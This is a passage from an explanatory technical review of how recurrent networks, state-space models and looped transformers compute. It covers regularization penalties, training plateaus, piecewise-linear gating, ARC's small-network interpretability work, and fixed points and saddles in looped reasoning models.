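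The penalty also works less well for ReLU units than for linear ones. The original version pushes Aᵢᵢ toward 1, which preserves both positive and negative values. Brenner and Koppe's version pushes the sum Aᵢᵢ + Wᵢᵢ toward 1 for a ReLU unit, but this sum is the unit's slope only while its value is positive. When the value is negative, the slope is Aᵢᵢ alone. If both weights start near zero and the penalty pushes them equally, each ends near 0.5, and a negative value roughly halves at every step.

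In networks with few ReLUs, the penalized units are mostly linear, so this doesn't arise. With fifty ReLUs, it affects every penalized unit. The penalty also pulls their biases toward zero, making it harder for training to keep a unit permanently positive. The penalty may account for some of the poor performance of fully nonlinear networks, but further tests are needed to show whether it explains the whole pattern across the four nonlinear functions.

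The direct evidence about the penalty is mixed. The penalty clearly improved accuracy on classifying spoken commands and handwritten digits read pixel by pixel. On the copy task, purely linear networks scored between 40 and 70 per cent across different sizes and penalty strengths, with no clear trend. Training networks with one ReLU and with fifty, each with and without the penalty, would show how much the penalty contributes to the difference between them.

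### Long plateaus and sudden learning

Bifurcations can disrupt training, but a network may also need a sudden change in its dynamics before it can learn at all. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) studied this by training 40-unit piecewise-linear networks to add two marked numbers within 40 steps. Accuracy stayed low for a long "search phase" and then rose abruptly, after 120 passes through the training data in one network and about 2,500 in another.

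Just before the rise, the network's slow points shifted into a new arrangement within a few passes. In the slower network, an earlier rearrangement had produced only a brief spike in the loss, but it left behind part of the structure that the final solution used. The gradients became unstable during both events, as they do at a bifurcation, so a method that suppressed every such instability could have delayed learning.

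These changes were not always bifurcations. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks whose autonomous dynamics reduce to a single variable, so that they could count the fixed points exactly. Of the 97 that learned the task, about a fifth had only one fixed point throughout and never bifurcated. These networks instead developed a flat stretch where the state moves very slowly. Accuracy rose with the length of this stretch but had no clear relation to the number of fixed points.

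In piecewise-linear networks, the weight updates aligned poorly with the direction toward the network's final weights during the plateau and much better after the rise. Gradient descent seems good at refining a suitable structure but slow to find one.

Manifold-attractor regularization shortened the plateau in training. The plateau disappeared when half the units started with self-connections of 1 and no other recurrent weights or biases. With ordinary starting weights and the penalty alone, the plateau ended earlier. In these networks, a decoder could read both numbers until the end of the trial from the penalized units but not from the others.

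Haputhanthri and colleagues then proposed temporal consistency regularization, which penalizes the squared change in a group of units from one step to the next and so works for any architecture. They tested it on tanh networks with very strong starting connections. The task was to judge which of two input channels carried more pulses. None of 20 networks learned it in 30,000 passes without the penalty, while 14 of 20 learned it with the penalty. The benefit was small when the starting connections were already suitable, and a strong penalty often slowed learning after the sudden rise.

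They expect it to hurt on tasks that need rapidly changing activity, which could include the copy task, depending on how the network solves it. At equal amplitude, a memory that repeats every eight steps would incur about 150 times the penalty of one that repeats every 100, the same ratio as with manifold-attractor regularization.

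## What else has been explained by analysing recurrent networks this way?

The copy network has to keep eight symbols in order through a long delay. Most of the other tasks in Brenner and Koppe's study need less memory and more processing, and the networks that solved them usually did so without a cycle. They typically kept one running quantity in a slow linear mode and used a few PWL units to switch between linear regions when the task required a different rule.

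### A running total

Brenner and Koppe trained networks to classify film reviews. The networks read up to 128 words and answered from their last hidden state. Their inputs were pretrained word vectors, which already separate words like "good" and "bad", passed through a small nonlinear encoder. After training, the recurrence had one slow mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, and its other eigenvalues were much smaller. The state made large moves only at strongly charged words such as "worst" or "terrible", and it moved along the slow mode's eigenvector, the direction that holds 98 per cent of the variance.

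Researchers often call this mechanism a line attractor, but Brenner and Koppe note that their linear networks have only one fixed point, toward which the total slowly decays.

Networks with no PWL units classified reviews about as well as networks with 100. A linear recurrence adds the same amount for "good" whether or not the word before it was "not", so it can't make "not" reverse the effect of "good". Either such reversals matter little when classifying a whole review, or the nonlinear networks did not learn to use them.

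Slow integration also appeared in networks that classified spoken commands and handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, but there some nonlinearity helped. In a digit network with 50 PWL units, the final states for images of the same digit shared about 48 of the 50 signs, so each digit had its own small group of linear regions. The largest eigenvalue was close to 1 in every group but differed slightly between digits. These differences compound over the 784 pixels of an image, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1.001 grows 2.2-fold, while one with an eigenvalue of 1 stays the same size. Brenner and Koppe think this separates the digits, but the evidence is a correlation, and the different pen strokes also push the states in different directions.

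### Gating in the addition problem

In the addition problem, the network receives a random number xₜ and a mark mₜ at each step. The mark is 1 at two random steps and 0 at all others, and after 100 steps the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers.

A linear network cannot do this, and Brenner and Koppe give a short proof. Unrolling a linear recurrence with a linear readout gives

y = Σ (αₜ xₜ + βₜ mₜ) + γ

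where the weights alone determine αₜ, βₜ and γ. If we raise the number at step t by 0.5, the output changes by 0.5αₜ on every trial. The correct answer should rise by 0.5 when step t is marked and stay the same when it is not. That would require αₜ to be 1 on some trials and 0 on others, but it is a constant.

The linear networks had a mean squared error of 0.15. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, as is usual for this task, a network that always answers 1 has an error of 0.167.

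One ReLU is enough to get around the proof. Take a PWL unit p and a linear unit l with

pₜ = xₜ + mₜ − 1

lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + max(0, pₜ₋₁)

On a marked step, p equals the number, and l adds it to the total one step later. On an unmarked step, p is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the number isn't added. The bitcode is 1 only at the marked steps.

Brenner and Koppe's trained networks used a less direct version of this. In a network with two PWL units, the state stayed in one region except at the two marked steps, when it briefly crossed into another. The output drifted upward at a steady rate on every trial, and each marked number moved it to a higher path with the same slope, so it reached the right sum at step 100. Because the drift contributes to the sum, this network should give the wrong answer on a longer sequence, whereas the two-unit network above would not.

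They argue that ReLUs suit the task because the task's two operations, drifting and adding, fit into separate linear regions, whereas a smooth function such as tanh can only approximate this. The errors of networks with three nonlinear units only partly support the argument. ReLU reached 0.0003 and tanh 0.0009, but the smooth GELU did best, at 0.0002. Hardtanh, which is piecewise linear, had the largest average error, 0.004, and the spread between its runs was larger than that average.

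### Choosing between rules

Some tasks require opposite responses to the same input. In Brenner and Koppe's context-dependent integration task, the network receives a cue and then 100 noisy numbers. In one context it must report whether their sum is positive or negative, and in the other it must give the opposite answer.

In a linear network, the cue can only add a constant to the output, so a given number changes the output by the same amount in both contexts. Such a network could still get 75 per cent right by integrating correctly in one context and always giving the same answer in the other. But the linear networks stayed at 50 per cent however many units they had, because the usual classification loss penalises confident mistakes. The two contexts are mirror images, so the linear solution with the lowest loss gives both answers equal probability in each context.

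A network with one linear and one PWL unit reached 96 per cent. The PWL unit stayed positive throughout the first context and was mostly negative in the second, which reversed the direction in which the linear unit accumulated evidence. A simple way to get such a reversal is to send the evidence along two routes, one direct with a weight of −1 and one through the PWL unit with a weight of 2. The total weight is then 1 when the unit is on and −1 when it is off.

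Brenner and Koppe then used the same approach to model a rat that had to switch between two rules. On each trial the rat heard a sound and had to respond or hold back, depending on the sound's location under one rule and its pitch under the other. They used recordings of the auditory cortex from the 723 trials in one session on which the rat chose correctly. They trained the networks to reproduce both the rat's choices and the neurons' spikes from the same hidden state.

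When the sound began, 97 per cent of the trials with conflicting rules were in linear regions used by only one rule in successful networks (over 99 per cent accuracy), compared with 32 per cent in unsuccessful networks. Across networks, this separation correlated with accuracy at r = 0.66. Part of the correlation may come from the number of PWL units, because accuracy rose with more units, and more units also create more regions, which makes two trials less likely to share one by chance. Comparing networks with the same number of PWL units would remove this effect.

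The main text says that the linear networks were at chance on this task, but an appendix gives about 87 per cent in the joint training. They responded whenever the sound came from the left or had a low pitch, regardless of the rule. Two of the task's four blocks vary only one feature of the sound, and this strategy is always right there. In the other two blocks, it fails on two of the eight combinations of sound and rule. With blocks of equal size, that gives 87.5 per cent, so the linear networks seem to have found the best strategy that ignores the rule. The appendix also mentions three-unit linear networks that often solved the task perfectly when trained on the choices alone. By the argument above, that is possible only if something else, such as the length of the trials, revealed the rule.

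The model's spike trains correlated with the recorded ones at 0.36, close to the 0.371 between two random samples from the model itself. By this measure the model is a plausible description of the recordings, but the match cannot establish that the rat's cortex also switches between linear regimes.

### Eleven tasks in one network

In Brenner and Koppe's 11-task experiment, linear networks solved only two tasks. Adding a single PWL unit improved performance on nearly all the others. Several tasks came in pairs, such as responding toward a remembered direction ("pro") or away from it ("anti"). A linear network can learn either version alone but not both, for the reason given above. With one PWL unit, the network used one side of the unit's boundary for the pro version and the other side for the anti version, and several pairs shared the same boundary.

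To measure sharing between tasks, Brenner and Koppe compared how often each task visited each linear region. With four PWL units, the pro and anti tasks formed separate clusters, and these patterns were similar across five training runs. With 64 PWL units, the similarity between tasks almost vanished. They conclude that fully nonlinear networks learn a separate solution for each task.

The measure exaggerates this difference because it treats two bitcodes as unrelated even if they differ in only one of 64 signs, when the corresponding matrices differ in only one column. If each sign has an independent 6 per cent chance of differing between two states, the bitcodes match completely only 2 per cent of the time. Counting how many signs differ, as Brenner and Koppe did for the digits, would show whether the tasks still used neighbouring regions.

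Linear regions also corresponded to grammar in the SCAN benchmark, where a network must turn commands such as "run left after walk right" into a list of actions. Brenner and Koppe used one AL-RNN to read the command and a second to produce the actions. The pair could reach 99 per cent accuracy when only the reader was linear, but stayed below 80 per cent whenever the producer was linear. In one network whose producer had four PWL units, the producer started in different regions for commands containing "and" and commands containing "after". One of these units turned positive just before the network moved from one part of a command to the next.

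### Networks small enough to explain completely

Brenner and Koppe's explanations identify a mechanism, but they don't derive the network's accuracy from its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, holds explanations to that stricter standard. For ARC, explaining a network means deducing an estimate of its performance from its structure rather than from test examples. For the explanation to be complete, the surprising coincidences in it, measured in bits, should total no more than the bits of optimization that training used to select the network. ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

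ARC has most often studied networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these networks reads two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. It has two ReLU units and no biases, and its 10 parameters are two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights.

A hand-built version shows how such a network can work. After the first input, the two units hold max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁), so the first minus the second is x₁. The recurrent weights then subtract this difference from the first unit's input and add it to the second's, while x₂ enters the two units with weights of 1 and −1. The units end as max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the first is active only when x₁ is smaller and the second only when x₂ is smaller.

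The trained network's weights are slightly different, so its two ReLUs do not switch at exactly the same place. Rays from the origin divide the plane of x₁ and x₂ into six wedges, and the network is linear within each. In four wedges, comparing two coefficients proves that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the correct answer changes. The network is accurate there because its two coefficients are almost equal in size, which puts its decision line very close to the correct one. The mistakes lie in thin slivers between the two lines, which together take up about one part in 13,000 of the plane, or 0.03 degrees, in agreement with the measured error rate.

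ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four easy wedges for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for about 22. Training probably needed about that much search to make the coefficients nearly equal, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

Analysing the pieces one by one soon stops working as networks grow. The next network has 32 parameters and four ReLUs, reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among its units to reduce the number of cases, and thinks it more or less understands the network. The largest network ARC has analysed in detail has 432 parameters and 16 ReLUs, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Over ten steps, its ReLUs could follow up to 2¹⁶⁰ on–off patterns.

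ARC found that two units in the trained network form a small self-contained circuit, and that three more build on it to compute quantities such as the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest one. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network connect densely to one another, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. ARC also has no estimate of how much its approximations affect the accuracy.

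One reader of ARC's post found that a group of four units is well described by a linear combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992). Another found that the hidden state follows a spiral through time, and that the readout translates its phase into a position in the sequence, much as a circulating memory would. The same reader found that the on–off pattern of the ReLUs is quite stable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. The spectral radius of these matrices (the largest absolute value among their eigenvalues) was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came before the second-largest, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the order was reversed. None of this has yet produced an estimate of the accuracy.

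### When the nonlinearity sits between layers

Most of these analyses depend on the nonlinearity being inside the recurrence. But current recurrent models for long sequences, such as S4, keep each layer's recurrence linear and put the nonlinearity between layers. Brenner and Koppe tested S4 and linear transformers on the addition problem, with nonlinearity in every layer, in the last layer only, or nowhere. The error was about 0.001 for all three S4 versions and for the linear transformer with nonlinearity in every layer, and about 0.0001 for the other two linear transformers.

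Surprisingly, the versions without nonlinearity succeeded. Brenner and Koppe attribute this to their multiple layers, but a stack of linear layers is still a linear function of its inputs, so the proof above applies to it. Something else in these models must be nonlinear. Linear attention multiplies several quantities that all depend on the input, which would be enough to gate a number by its mark. In S4, the nonlinearity may come from a normalization or gating step inside the layers.

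Two stacked layers are enough to see why the usual tools reveal less here. Let u be the state of the first layer, v the state of the second and g the nonlinear function between them:

uₜ = A₁ uₜ₋₁ + B₁ sₜ

vₜ = A₂ vₜ₋₁ + B₂ g(uₜ)

The Jacobian of the combined state is block lower triangular, with A₁ and A₂ on its diagonal, because the second layer does not feed back into the first. Its eigenvalues are those of A₁ and A₂, and they do not depend on g, which appears only below the diagonal. If all the eigenvalues have modulus below 1, the stack has exactly one fixed point and no cycles for any constant input, whatever g is. So the fixed point and the spectrum are easy to compute, but they don't describe the gating or switching the network has learned. This argument no longer holds once a language model generates text, because its outputs become inputs.

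Mamba, a widely used successor of S4, has a transition matrix that depends on the input. Its matrix A is a fixed parameter, but the input sets the step size, so each step has its own transition matrix (*Mamba Modulation*, 2025). In the original design, a step multiplies each component of the state by exp(Δa), where a is negative and Δ is the step size. With a = −1, a token that sets Δ to 0.01 preserves 99 per cent of the component, and one that sets it to 2 preserves 14 per cent. A token can therefore act as a switch, as a PWL unit does.

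These factors are always between 0 and 1, so a single layer can neither rotate its state nor reverse its sign. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that Mamba's constraints keep it from solving many tasks that require tracking a state, such as counting in a cycle. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A recurrence can solve it by flipping the sign of one value at each 1 and leaving it unchanged at each 0, but this requires an eigenvalue that depends on the input and can equal −1. A ring of cells like the one that solves the copy task would also need eigenvalues that Mamba's layers lack.

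Cycles can still appear if the model's outputs influence its inputs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained Mamba and two older kinds of recurrent network to act in mazes and simple video games. Each agent played many episodes of the same task without resetting its memory. Once it had adapted, its hidden state traced a closed loop in a principal-component plot and returned to the loop after a disturbance. Over 1,000 steps, small differences shrank in the trained networks and grew in untrained ones.

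Li and colleagues attribute these loops to the repeating episodes, which give the network a nearly periodic input. Any network in which differences between states shrink over time will settle into a periodic orbit when its input is periodic. The cycle therefore reflects the agent's routine more than how it stores information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that also need input to keep moving. Without input they have a single fixed point, and random input keeps the state on closed orbits that widen as the input varies more.

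State-space language models have been studied less, and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research into the internal mechanisms of language models still concentrates on transformers. One reason, according to *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), is that analysts can plot a transformer's attention weights, while a state-space model passes information along implicitly in its hidden state. The Max Planck Society's press release about Brenner and Koppe's work, *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026), presents a small amount of nonlinearity as a design principle for modern sequence models. So far, the evidence comes mainly from single-layer networks of up to 128 units.

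### Models that loop over a problem

Fixed-point analysis has been more productive for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before giving an answer. Each repetition is another stage of computation on the same input rather than a step in time, but the update has the same form as a recurrent network's.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 loops on school maths problems. In three of them, the state after each layer quickly settled to a constant value, different for each layer. The state therefore follows a closed path through the layers, and each point on the path is a fixed point of one whole loop. Similarly, each point of a k-cycle in an ordinary recurrent network is a fixed point of k steps. The closed path is visible in a principal-component plot, and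 distances measured in the full state confirm that the projection didn't create it. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

Convergence erases the starting state, which would destroy a memory like the copy network's. The three models that converge avoid this problem because they feed the original input back into every loop. Blayney and colleagues also studied retrofitted models, which are existing language models with an added loop, and found that the linear part of the update had a spectral radius between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.52, about half a per cent of an initial difference between two states remains after eight loops, if the nonlinear part is ignored.

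Genuine oscillations between loops were rare. Without a system prompt, about 0.02 per cent of tokens in the Huginn model failed to reach a fixed point. A long prompt describing a persona raised this to 0.14 per cent. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them.

Stability matters when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which one number set the spectral radius of the linear part. Performance stayed steady far beyond the training depth when the number was 0.25, but got worse when it was 1. Yang, Han and colleagues found a similar problem in Ouro, whose accuracy on maths problems fell 20.47 per cent from its peak after eight loops (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026). Adding a training penalty on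 the spectral radius of the Jacobian and varying the number of loops during training reduced the drop to 8.26 per cent and improved the peak by 4.01 per cent.

A recurrent network can settle into a stable state that is a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent model that solves 55.0 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. On some puzzles it had several stable fixed points, and it went to the one nearest its starting state, whether or not that was the solution. It also failed on nearly complete puzzles, keeping its answer stable only 75 per cent of the time when just a row or a single cell was missing.

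Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this instability but raised accuracy only to 59.9 per cent. Ren and Liu then had the model solve several relabelled copies of each puzzle, took a vote among versions of the model saved at different points in training, and reached 96.9 per cent. Most of the gain came from giving the model more starting points, as one would expect if the model failed mainly because it landed in the wrong basin.

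Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied how such models reach the right answer. For each puzzle, they varied the model's starting state over a grid and recorded how many loops it needed. This number varied smoothly across the grid for easy puzzles but formed a fractal pattern for hard ones, so a tiny change in the starting state could make the model take far longer. Principal-component plots showed slow trajectories lingering near saddles, where the decoded answer was almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit. The state wandered irregularly before settling, which is called transient chaos.

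Lai and colleagues locate these saddles with an indicator that measures the largest distance between the decoded answers from neighbouring starting states. Despite having "Lyapunov" in its name, it does not measure a long-run growth rate. They left out cases where fewer than 90 per cent of the starting states led to the same final answer, so their link between difficulty and fractal maps applies to puzzles that the model answers consistently.

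Some looped models do not settle. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a maximum Lyapunov exponent of 0.196 for a language model that repeats one attention layer, so small differences grow by about 22 per cent per iteration. The model's loss on new text was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

To see where the saddles come from, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and every finite-time Lyapunov exponent was negative. After about 150,000 training steps, a bifurcation turned the wrong fixed points into saddles, so the model's state could move away from a wrong answer instead of getting stuck there, and the model began to reach the correct solution. Positive exponents appeared at the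 same time, but only for the unknowns that cannot be found by simple substitution.
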